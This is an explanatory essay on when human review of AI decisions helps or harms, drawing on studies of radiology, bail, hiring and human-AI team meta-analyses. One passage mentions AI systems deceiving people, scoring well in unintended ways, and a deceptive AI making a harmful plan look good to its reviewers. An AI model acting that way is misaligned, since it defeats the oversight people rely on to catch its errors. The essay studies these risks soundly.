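Even if an AI made fewer errors than any person, there might still be reasons to have a person make the final decision. The most familiar is that somebody should be answerable for it. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warns that using an AI application may make it unclear which human is responsible for a decision. If a bank officer signs each loan refusal, the applicant knows who refused. But the law can also hold the bank answerable for an AI that acts alone. The officer's signature adds accountability only if the officer had the information and the power to decide otherwise, because an officer without them is just taking the blame for the AI's decision.

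People affected by a decision may also need a chance to contest it. A loan applicant may know that a missed payment was the bank's mistake, which the AI has no record of. An appeal after the refusal may be enough, because the bank can still approve the loan. But an appeal can't undo a fatal dose or a night in jail. The right to contest therefore requires a person to be involved before an irreversible action, but for many other actions it requires only a person who can hear the appeal and change the result.

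Copies of one AI also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a system makes *n* decisions, each with probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors in any two cases have a correlation of *ρ*. The average number of errors is *np*, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far the total tends to stray from that average, is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

A system that makes 1,000 decisions with a 5% error rate will make 50 errors on average. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 7. If they have a correlation of 0.1, it is about 69, so some batches will contain far more than 50 errors. Average accuracy is 95% in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference. A hospital that can handle 50 errors a month may be overwhelmed by several hundred at once.

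A human check reduces this risk only if the person has separate evidence. Mitchell and colleagues recount that in 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The comparison worked because the systems didn't all share the fault. An officer with only the faulty display might have approved a response.

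Trials can easily miss rare shared failures. In a hypothetical example, removing the reviewers saves a company $4 million a year but adds a 1% annual chance of a shared failure that costs $500 million. The expected loss is $5 million a year, which exceeds the savings, so the reviewers are worth keeping. Yet there is a 97% chance that no such failure would occur during a three-year trial, and the results would then show only the savings.

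The remaining reason is that the AI may pursue the wrong aim. *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical AI that, when asked to prevent human suffering, comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. Anyone reviewing them would reject the first, but an agent that scored it higher would carry it out. Adewumi and colleagues cite less extreme behaviour in real systems, including deception and scoring well on a task in ways the developers didn't intend.

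Reading an AI's plan protects people when a bad plan looks bad, but much less when the AI is deceptive and can make a harmful plan look good. The person reading the plan may also have the wrong aim. As Gwern notes, people can misuse even a safe tool.

### When approval becomes a formality

All four reasons assume that the person really decides. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that they rest on the same assumption, although the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight required. He argues that the policies can then do harm by creating a false sense of security, making faulty algorithms seem acceptable, and helping vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the results.

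High case volume and trust in the AI both tend to make human approval a formality. A reviewer who must clear 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the reviewer sees an error about once every two and a half working days, and each correct case in between is a reason to check the next less carefully. The company still pays for the approval step, but the AI in effect acts alone.

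Defenders of human review can reply that this counts against badly designed reviews. In a better design, the reviewer forms a judgement before seeing the AI's, as the radiologists in the Stockholm trial did. Otherwise the reviewer can adopt the AI's mistakes instead of catching them. The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse and enough time to examine the evidence. If approving takes one click while refusing takes a form and a call to a manager, reviewers will tend to approve regardless of their instructions.

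The reply is good, but these improvements use up much of the time and money that the AI was meant to save. At ten minutes a case, a reviewer handles 48 cases a day, so an office with 10,000 cases a day would need 209 reviewers, compared with 25 at the faster pace. Asking reviewers for an independent judgement first also means they duplicate the AI's work, which may be worthwhile for a cancer scan but makes no sense for a spam filter.

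Defenders of human review also can't blame every failure on its design, because then no evidence could count against it. Green proposes that before government agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to show that evidence supports the human oversight they plan, and then submit that case to public review. A hospital could run its own test by planting known errors among the AI's recommendations in a simulation and counting how many its doctors catch. If the doctors still miss most of the errors when they have time, separate evidence and the power to refuse, their approval offers little protection, and the hospital needs another way to protect patients.

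## The case for dividing decisions between people and AI

A hospital can let an AI act alone on some decisions and keep a doctor for the rest, instead of having a doctor approve every decision or having no doctor at all. People who hold this third view think the argument over removing the human is usually about whole jobs, even though an organisation can choose separately for each case, moment or action.

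In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) criticised the assumption that people must automate "all instances or none" of a task. They studied photographs of the retina, which doctors use to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the images and an AI on about 4%. When the AI graded some images and doctors graded the others, the error rate fell to about 3.5%.

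The division helped because the AI's errors were unevenly spread. The AI made none on about 40% of the images and far more than average on a small group, which doctors could grade instead. Leaving the easy images to the AI also freed enough time for several doctors to look at each difficult one. But these figures don't include results for doctors who saw the AI's grade on every image, so they can't show how much of the improvement required removing anyone.

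### Four ways to divide

Dividing by case, as with the retina images, works when people can tell in advance which cases the AI handles reliably. Other tasks are better divided by time. Automatic emergency braking acts when a driver can't react in time, and the driver then takes over again. Security software can immediately cut an infected computer off from the network and leave an analyst to decide when to reconnect it. The person must still deal with the results of the machine's action, and some can't be undone, such as a rear-end collision caused by hard braking.

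An organisation can also divide decisions by reversibility, letting the AI take only the steps that people can undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes stricter limits on sending an email than on drafting one, and on deleting a database than on flagging an entry in it. It also considers how much damage a failure could do and how easily someone could check the result. Whether a step is reversible often depends on how soon someone notices the mistake. A bank can release a payment that its AI wrongly blocked, but that may be too late for a customer who needed the money that morning to buy a house.

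With prior authorisation, a person decides the rule rather than each case. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024) describes a similar arrangement, delegated autonomy, in which a system has authority to decide within predefined rules and constraints. For example, a shop manager might authorise an AI to pay any refund under $50 to a customer with no earlier claims. The manager can spend a week on that rule and test it on last year's claims, but a single $30 refund wouldn't justify that effort. However, the manager won't see anything unusual about a particular claim unless the rule requires the AI to look for it.

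All four divisions let the AI act alone in some part of the job, so each still raises the question of whether removing the human is a gain. The answer can differ from one part to another.

### The rule for assigning cases

Suppose that a case *x* can go to the AI alone, to a person alone or to a person who sees the AI's output. Let l_A(x), l_H(x) and l_HA(x) be the expected losses from errors in those three arrangements, and let *c* be the cost of the person's time. The best choice is the one with the smallest total:

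l_A(x), l_H(x) + c, or l_HA(x) + c

In this invented example, a hospital has three scans to read, and a doctor's time costs 3 units per scan.

| Scan | AI alone | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and clear | 2 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 1 + 3 = 4 | AI alone |
| Rare disease absent from the AI's training | 30 | 8 + 3 = 11 | 12 + 3 = 15 | Doctor alone |
| Faint shadow | 15 | 14 + 3 = 17 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Doctor with AI |

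On the routine scan, the doctor with the AI would make slightly fewer errors than the AI alone, but the improvement would be too small to justify the doctor's time. On the rare disease, the AI's wrong answer would mislead the doctor. On the faint shadow, the doctor and the AI would notice different things, so they would do much better together than either would alone.

Dividing the scans this way gives a total loss of 22, compared with 47 if the AI reads all three alone and 28 if a doctor reads all three with the AI. Removing the doctor accounts for only 2 units of the improvement from 28 to 22, because the hospital could reduce the loss to 24 by keeping a doctor on every scan and hiding the AI's answer on the rare disease.

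*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that if people weighed the AI's estimate correctly, a designer who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to automate any case. The AI should act alone only where people misuse its output, where involving them costs more than they contribute, or where they would decide too late.

The cost of a person's time also varies. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* that consulting a specialist may cost more when the specialist is busy or the case is urgent. AI advice can add to the cost, because an expert who disagrees with the AI has to work out who is right. Strictly, then, *c* should be higher for a doctor with the AI than for a doctor alone. Because of this added cost, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) recommend in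 *The Value of AI Advice* that advice be withheld where it is likely to cost more than it adds.

### Learning to defer

Nobody knows the three losses for a new case, so a hospital has to estimate them from past ones. Learning to defer is a machine learning approach that tries to do this automatically. Researchers train a router, a model that either uses the AI's prediction or passes the case to a person. It learns from past cases where the AI's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer are all known.

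*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea to work in the 1950s on programs that decline to answer when unsure. Learning to defer also compares the AI with the person. If all errors are equally bad and the person's time is free, the router should pass a case to the person when the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right. The AI should therefore keep a case it is 60% likely to get right if the person's chance is only 55%, but hand over a case it is 90% likely to get right if the person's chance is 95%.

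This standard version leaves out the option of a person who sees the AI's output. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) added that option and tested it on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, radiologists alone 91.9% and radiologists with the AI 92.3%. A router with all three options reached 97.5% accuracy while sending 38.2% of cases to radiologists. A router that could choose only between the AI and an unaided radiologist did no better than the AI alone.

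The three-option router did just as well when its only input was which of 14 conditions was being assessed. Without any information about the image, it can't have learned to spot difficult scans, so it must have learned which conditions to leave to the AI and which to send to a radiologist, with or without AI help. A hospital could write such a rule as a one-page list of conditions.

The gain may be smaller in a real hospital. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into a single hypothetical reader. Three options also did best on two larger sets of X-rays, but there the researchers had to simulate the radiologists' readings with AI help. Other evidence suggests the third option is less useful. For example, in a radiology experiment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the best assignment rarely paired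 a radiologist with the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues asked people recruited online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and showed them the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned to each. They used the answers of 1,501 participants to predict how accurate several designs would be on this single task.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
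| People who always see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.8% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 75.1% |

Advice from the AI adds 6.2 percentage points, and letting the AI decide alone when it is confident adds another 1.6. A second experiment confirmed the general pattern. Participants trusted their own judgement too much, so they overruled the AI too often when it was confident. They were still useful when it was unsure, and were right about 62% of the time on statements that GPT-4o rated as equally likely to be true or false.

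That advantage may not last. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, dividing the work was barely more accurate than leaving it all to the AI. But these participants were untrained people looking up facts that the AI might already know. A doctor who has examined a patient has more to contribute than they did.

Few experiments have directly tested dividing tasks between people and AI. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* describes a review of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, only three of which divided the tasks according to what each did best.

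### A proposal for healthcare

In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose that AI should act alone for some patients, support a clinician for others and leave the rest to a clinician. They argue that requiring clinicians to check everything adds to their work and may get them blamed for AI errors they had no good way to detect.

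Their example is COBIx, an AI tool that sorts bowel biopsies into normal and four kinds of abnormal. Under the proposal:

- The AI could issue the report alone if it was confident that the biopsy was normal and the doctor who took it had seen nothing abnormal in the bowel.
- A pathologist would decide with the AI's help if the AI was confident that the biopsy was abnormal.
- A pathologist would decide without the AI if the slide was unsuitable, or if the patient had had a transplant and might have a complication that the AI had never learned to recognise.

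If the AI called a biopsy normal but the doctor had seen something abnormal, a pathologist would have to review it. The doctor's observation is separate evidence, so this check helps catch the AI's errors without requiring a person to reread every slide.

Between 30% and 40% of these biopsies are normal, which limits how many the AI could report alone. The share of time saved would probably be smaller still because, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, clinicians usually deal with normal cases fastest. If 35 biopsies in 100 were normal and took two minutes each, while the others took ten, handing all the normal ones to the AI would remove 35% of the cases but only about 10% of the work.

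### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that the router has to detect when the AI is wrong, and a router that could always do this could simply correct the AI. Defenders of division can reply that the router only needs to recognise the kinds of case in which errors are common. The benefit depends heavily on how well it does this. Suppose an AI makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases, and a router sends 300 of the cases to people, who get 5% of them wrong. If the router picks at random, it removes about 12 of the AI's errors and adds 15 human ones. If the 300 cases include 32 of the AI's errors, the total falls from 40 to 23. But cases that are hard for the AI may be hard for people too. If people get 10% of the 300 wrong, the total is 38, only two fewer than the AI makes alone.

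The router also has to estimate when the person is likely to be wrong, and that can change within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their router uses the person's recent record to send fewer cases to someone whose accuracy is falling. It beat standard methods in tests with simulated experts. In a real clinic, though, it may take months to find out whether a radiologist was right.

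Unusual cases are a harder problem because confidence scores often fail on them. An AI that has never seen a disease may confidently classify the patient as healthy, so the router won't involve a doctor. Jia and colleagues address this by using information from outside the AI, such as a history of transplants. This works for exceptions that someone has thought of. Random audits can find others, but they easily miss rare ones. If ten of the 100,000 cases an AI handles alone involve an unknown disease, auditors who check 1% of the 100,000 have only about a one in ten chance of seeing any of the ten.

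People who see only the hard cases may also lose practice. Jia and colleagues warn that trainees usually start with simple cases, and that clinicians who rarely see a normal result may begin to find disease where there is none. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*, Tomašev and colleagues recommend sometimes giving people tasks the AI could do, so that they keep the experience they need to intervene. This uses up some of the time saved, but if people do these tasks without seeing the AI's answers, their work can also be used to audit the AI.

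Finally, limited delegation tends to widen. A hospital that lets its AI report alone when it is 99% confident may lower the threshold to 97% after two radiologists leave. The hospital can even justify this under the assignment rule, since a shortage of doctors raises the cost of their time and so favours the AI, even though the AI has not improved. Whoever sets *c* strongly influences how many patients are seen by a doctor.

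Widening an AI's authority is sometimes reasonable. Karnofsky wanted AI to gain autonomy one function at a time, as experience showed that each step worked. The danger is that an organisation will widen the AI's authority without such evidence. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* calls for clear standards on how much autonomy a system may have and when it must refer a case to a person. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue certificates describing how autonomously an agent behaves. Such limits would help only if the organisation using the AI couldn't change them whenever it was short of staff.

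### Where the three views disagree

Most of the disagreement between advocates of autonomy, defenders of human approval and supporters of division comes down to five questions:

- Does a person's review make the decision more accurate? Emanuel and his co-authors expect doctors to make a good AI worse. Defenders of approval expect a well-designed review to catch errors, and supporters of division expect the answer to vary from case to case.
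- Is there time for a person to decide? If there isn't, advice is useless, though a person may still be able to set limits beforehand or take over afterwards.
- What should people compare an autonomous system's safety with? A driverless car may be safer than an average driver but not safer than a driver with the best available assistance.
- Is human time the scarce input? Where there are plenty of reviewers, keeping them may cost little. Where there are none, the alternative to an AI acting alone may be no decision at all.
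- Does an AI have to act in order to become capable? Gwern thinks that systems which act become more intelligent than systems which only advise. If so, keeping AI advisory has a cost that the assignment rule leaves out, because the rule takes the AI's ability as given.

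## Accuracy across many tasks: whether a human check helps or harms

Emanuel and his co-authors claim that doctors worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them, based partly on a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. That meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers far more than medicine. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI. Readers can use these three results to distinguish the benefit of giving people AI advice from the benefit of removing them.

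The experiments scored their tasks in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common measure, Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, adjusted slightly for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search the literature, choose the studies and extract the numbers, and did small checks themselves. The update draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

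| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 (370 results) | +0.53 (1,955 results) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (370 results) | −0.35 (171 results) |

Both analyses found that AI helps people, but that people with AI do worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. The loss looks larger in the update, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. Only 54 experiments in the update tested the AI alone, and leaving out the eight most unusual shrinks the estimated loss from −0.35 to −0.20.

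### Who was better to begin with

The average of −0.23 combines two opposite results. Where the AI alone beat people alone, adding people made the AI's results worse (*g* = −0.54). Where people did better alone, adding the AI improved their results (*g* = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

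| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, AI advice raises accuracy by 14 percentage points, and removing the people then adds another 4. On birds, advice raises accuracy by 9 points, but removing the people would then lower it by 17. To explain this pattern, Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

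The hotel review result and the −0.54 both support Emanuel's position. But the headline figure of −0.23 compares each team with whichever did better in that experiment, the person or the AI, so it doesn't estimate what an organisation would gain by removing people. An organisation that always chose the AI would have done worse than this baseline, because it would also have chosen the AI for the bird task, where the person did better.

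### What the averages leave open

The researchers could identify the better performer only after seeing the results, but an organisation has to choose beforehand. Choosing afterwards also tends to overstate the winner's lead, because part of it may be luck. Some experiments used as few as 15 images to estimate accuracy. An AI that is right 73% of the time in the long run typically scores about 11 percentage points above or below that on 15 images, compared with about 2 points on 500.

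A more serious limit is that in over 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its answer and a person then made the final decision. The −0.54 therefore measures the gain from removing people from that design, and other designs that keep them may work much better. In the three experiments that divided the task between a person and an AI, teams did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.22), but with so few results the true effect could easily be negative.

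In the update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams with some division of labour did better than other teams on both comparisons. They treat this as something to test in future experiments, because they tested many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests, and the studies of these teams may have differed in other ways.

The results also vary enormously, and in both analyses more than 90% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance in who took part. An average over hotel reviews, X-rays and essays therefore poorly predicts what will happen in any one workplace. Not all the results concern accuracy, since the update counts finishing faster as better performance.

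*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the 2024 analysis mostly covers simple classifiers that predate today's leading models. The update excludes simple classifiers and finds the same pattern, which partly answers this concern. But it includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so many of its results probably come from models that companies have since replaced.

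### Two opposite mistakes

A reviewer makes an AI more accurate only if they correct more errors than they add. In the bird task, the AI made 27 errors in every 100 cases, and reviewers removed 17 more errors than they added. In the hotel review task, they added four more than they removed.

Reviewers can overrule an AI too often (automation neglect) or too rarely (automation bias). Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and three reviewers check its work.

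| Reviewer | AI errors corrected, out of 10 | Right answers spoiled, out of 90 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 6 | 9 | 87% |
| Trusting | 2 | 1 | 91% |
| Discerning | 6 | 1 | 95% |

If a manager responded to the suspicious reviewer's results by telling everyone to trust the AI more, accuracy would rise from 87% to 91%, but eight of the AI's ten errors would get through. To match the discerning reviewer, people have to get better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and changing their general level of trust doesn't help with that.

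This is hard to teach. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested simple ways of helping people check GPT-4's answers. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. In one study, some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In another, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

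Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people talking to a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may therefore have done well with little skilful questioning, by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, and on factual questions that advantage shrinks as models improve.

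Reviewers may also follow or ignore advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes a decision's consequences for the judge, who may, for instance, expect less blame for a release that the algorithm supported.

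Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but the rate of misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. Getting reviewers to agree with an algorithm more often therefore doesn't necessarily improve their decisions.

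### Monitoring and lost skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they still leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, and have the operator watch the machine and take over when it fails.

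People are poorly suited to monitoring an automated system and to taking over when it fails. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Drivers supervising automated cars face the same difficulty. Operators also lose skills they don't use, yet when the machine fails, the situation is likely to be unusual and to demand more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

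The evidence on lost skill is mixed. Margondai and colleagues consider aviation the best-established case. Pilots who use automation largely keep their ability to handle the aircraft, but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. A reviewer needs those same skills. The evidence from colonoscopy, which supporters of the JAMA paper cite, is weaker. After doctors began using AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, down from 28.4% before. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.

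If Bainbridge is right, short experiments overstate how well people will check an AI after years of relying on it. The gain from removing reviewers could then grow because they got worse at checking, even if the AI never improved. Regular practice without the AI, which Tomašev and colleagues recommend, would slow this decline but take some time. Removing reviewers altogether saves that time but leaves nobody with recent practice if the AI has to be switched off.

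### When nobody sees the other outcome

In most laboratory experiments, the researchers know the right answer to every question, but courts and employers often never find out. A judge who jails a defendant will not learn whether that person would have come back for trial, and an employer rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have worked. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the problem arises because the data for judging a new system come from the decisions the system is meant to improve.

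For example, suppose a judge jails 40 of 100 defendants, and an algorithm would have released ten of those 40. The records look the same whether all ten would have returned to court, in which case the judge jailed them needlessly, or none would have, in which case the judge prevented ten missed court dates. Leaving these ten out of the comparison doesn't solve the problem, because they are among the cases where the judge and the algorithm disagree.

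Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial way around this, using records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the people the most lenient judges released, since those people's outcomes are on record. They then worked out which of these people an algorithm would have jailed if it had to be as strict as the other judges.

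Stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and had 18.7% fewer failures to appear in court. Jailing the same number of extra people in order of the algorithm's predicted risk would have reduced failures to appear by 32.9%. The judges missed some very risky defendants, releasing nearly half of the 1% whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

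Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated letting the algorithm decide every case. The algorithm could have reduced failures to appear by about 25% without jailing more people, or jailed about 42% fewer people without more failures to appear. This simulation requires a stronger assumption, that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The simulation would overstate the algorithm's advantage if judges had jailed people for good reasons that don't appear in the records, but the results were similar under fairly extreme assumptions about such reasons.

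These figures compare the algorithm with judges who didn't have its predictions, so they combine the gain from giving judges advice with the gain from removing them. Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use such predictions to help judges.

### Judges who can overrule the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, come closer to measuring the gain from removing the human. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. They estimated how many released defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had made every decision while releasing the same share of people as each judge. Keeping the release rate fixed matters because a judge can reduce misconduct just by jailing more people, which takes no skill at prediction.

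On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The skilled judges differed from the others in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the less skilled judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The two groups were similar in experience and politics and overrode the algorithm about as often, but far fewer of the skilled judges had worked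 in law enforcement.

In Ben-Michael and colleagues' trial in Wisconsin, by contrast, the formula alone tended to do worse than the judges. The formula's strictness may explain part of the difference between the two studies. In cases where judges didn't see the recommendation, they required cash bail 25% of the time, and the formula would have required it 36% of the time. The trial tested the formula with this stricter threshold, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness from their comparison.

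But strictness may not be the whole explanation. The formula's extra demands for bail didn't clearly catch more of the people who would go on to miss court or offend. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried treating a needless demand for bail as anywhere from a hundredth as bad to a hundred times as bad as a missed risk, and the evidence never clearly favoured the formula. The two studies used different algorithms in different courts, and the Wisconsin results come from interim data on 1,891 cases, so neither result can simply be applied to another city.

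*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed the wider research and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. If judges ignore an accurate algorithm, its advice improves decisions by close to zero, and nearly all of its advantage will appear to come from removing the judges. Some of that advantage might still be available with the judges in place if they learned to use the advice.

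### Managers who make exceptions

Hiring at private firms provides similar evidence. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that began using an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red as advice to managers, who could still hire whomever they preferred. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer, a large benefit in jobs where the typical worker leaves after 99 days.

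Managers often went against the test, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. Those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even compared with other managers at the same location. The exceptions also did not seem to bring in more productive workers at the firms that measured output.

The selective-labels problem remains, since nobody saw how the rejected green applicants would have done. Hoffman and colleagues also couldn't see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned down the job would look like one who had ignored the test. They used several methods to limit this problem, but their evidence is still weaker than what an experiment would provide if it took the choice away from some managers at random.

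Even if the pattern is causal, limiting exceptions may be better than banning them. A manager's first few exceptions may rest on something important from the interview, and later ones on a hunch. Suppose the first five exceptions each add 20 days to how long a worker stays, and the next ten each take away 15. A manager who makes all 15 exceptions loses 50 days overall. A ban would avoid that loss, but a limit of five would gain 100 days. Hoffman and colleagues raise the possibility of such limits, which would keep the manager while removing most of the harm.

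### When removal itself improves accuracy

Removing the person makes decisions more accurate when the AI is reliably better at the cases in question, the person has no useful information that the AI lacks, and no better way of combining the two is available. The hotel reviews meet the first condition and probably the second, since people and the AI judged the same reviews. We don't know whether they meet the third, because the experiment tried only forms of advice.

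The second condition concerns what people know, which they can contribute without making the decision. If drug treatment predicts whether a defendant will return to court, a court officer could record the treatment for the algorithm to use. This would preserve some of the skilled judges' advantage without letting the other judges override the algorithm. It works less well for knowledge that people can't easily record, such as a doctor's sense that a patient is hiding something.

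The third condition is the hardest to establish, because there may always be a better design that nobody has tried. A reasonable test is to compare removing the human with a few simple alternatives, such as limiting overrides or allowing them only from reviewers with a good record. Suppose a court has ten judges with equal caseloads. Overrides raise misconduct by 3 percentage points in the cases of each of nine judges and lower it by 3 points in the cases of the tenth. The average increase is 2.4 points, the same as Angelova and colleagues found.

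| Who may override the algorithm | Reduction in the court's misconduct rate |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.4 points |
| Only the skilled judge | 2.7 points |
| Only one of the other nine | 2.1 points |

Keeping the skilled judge's overrides is the most accurate option, but by only 0.3 points, and choosing the wrong judge would reduce accuracy by the same amount. The court should therefore keep one judge's overrides only if it is more than 50% sure it has found the skilled one. That would require a long record of outcomes, which the selective-labels problem makes hard to collect. Until the court has that record, removing every override would be more accurate, though it could still be the wrong choice if the judges prevent the most harmful mistakes.

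## Accuracy in medicine: AI alone, doctors with AI, and mixed designs

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists' readings of the same chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The study used 227 professional radiologists and 324 past cases from Stanford's hospitals. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

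The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, had been trained on 224,316 X-rays, and its only input was the image. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the history reduced their average error by 4%, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's estimate with the AI's was more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so the AI's advice could have made them more accurate.

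The average effect of zero combines benefits and harms. The AI's predictions helped radiologists when the predicted probability of a condition was close to zero, but made them less accurate when it was in the middle of the range.

### Counting the same evidence twice

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how radiologists change their minds. It uses the odds of a condition, which are the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent. It also uses the strength of the AI's evidence, which is how many times more likely the AI's output is when the condition is present than when it is absent.

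log(odds after seeing the AI) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds before)

For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* both equal 1. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own, which is called automation neglect.

They also counted evidence twice, the kind of misuse that Amin and colleagues describe. They behaved as if the AI's prediction were independent evidence, even though it was based on the same image they had looked at.

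In an invented example, a radiologist sees a faint patch and puts the chance of disease at 20%. The AI responds to the same patch with an output that is six times more likely for a sick patient than for a healthy one. If the patch is the only reason for that output, the output adds no information, and the estimate should stay at 20%. A radiologist who treated the output as independent evidence and gave it full weight would raise the estimate to 60%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues measured, it rises to about 32%.

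Underweighting the AI therefore limits the damage from double counting. If a hospital told this radiologist to trust the AI more, the estimate would move closer to 60%. Agarwal and colleagues prove that in their model, people who only underweight an AI can't be worse off for seeing its advice, so double counting is needed to explain the harm. Double counting also fits how radiologists responded when the AI gave a middling probability, between 20% and 60%. On average, they raised their own estimates when they should have lowered them.

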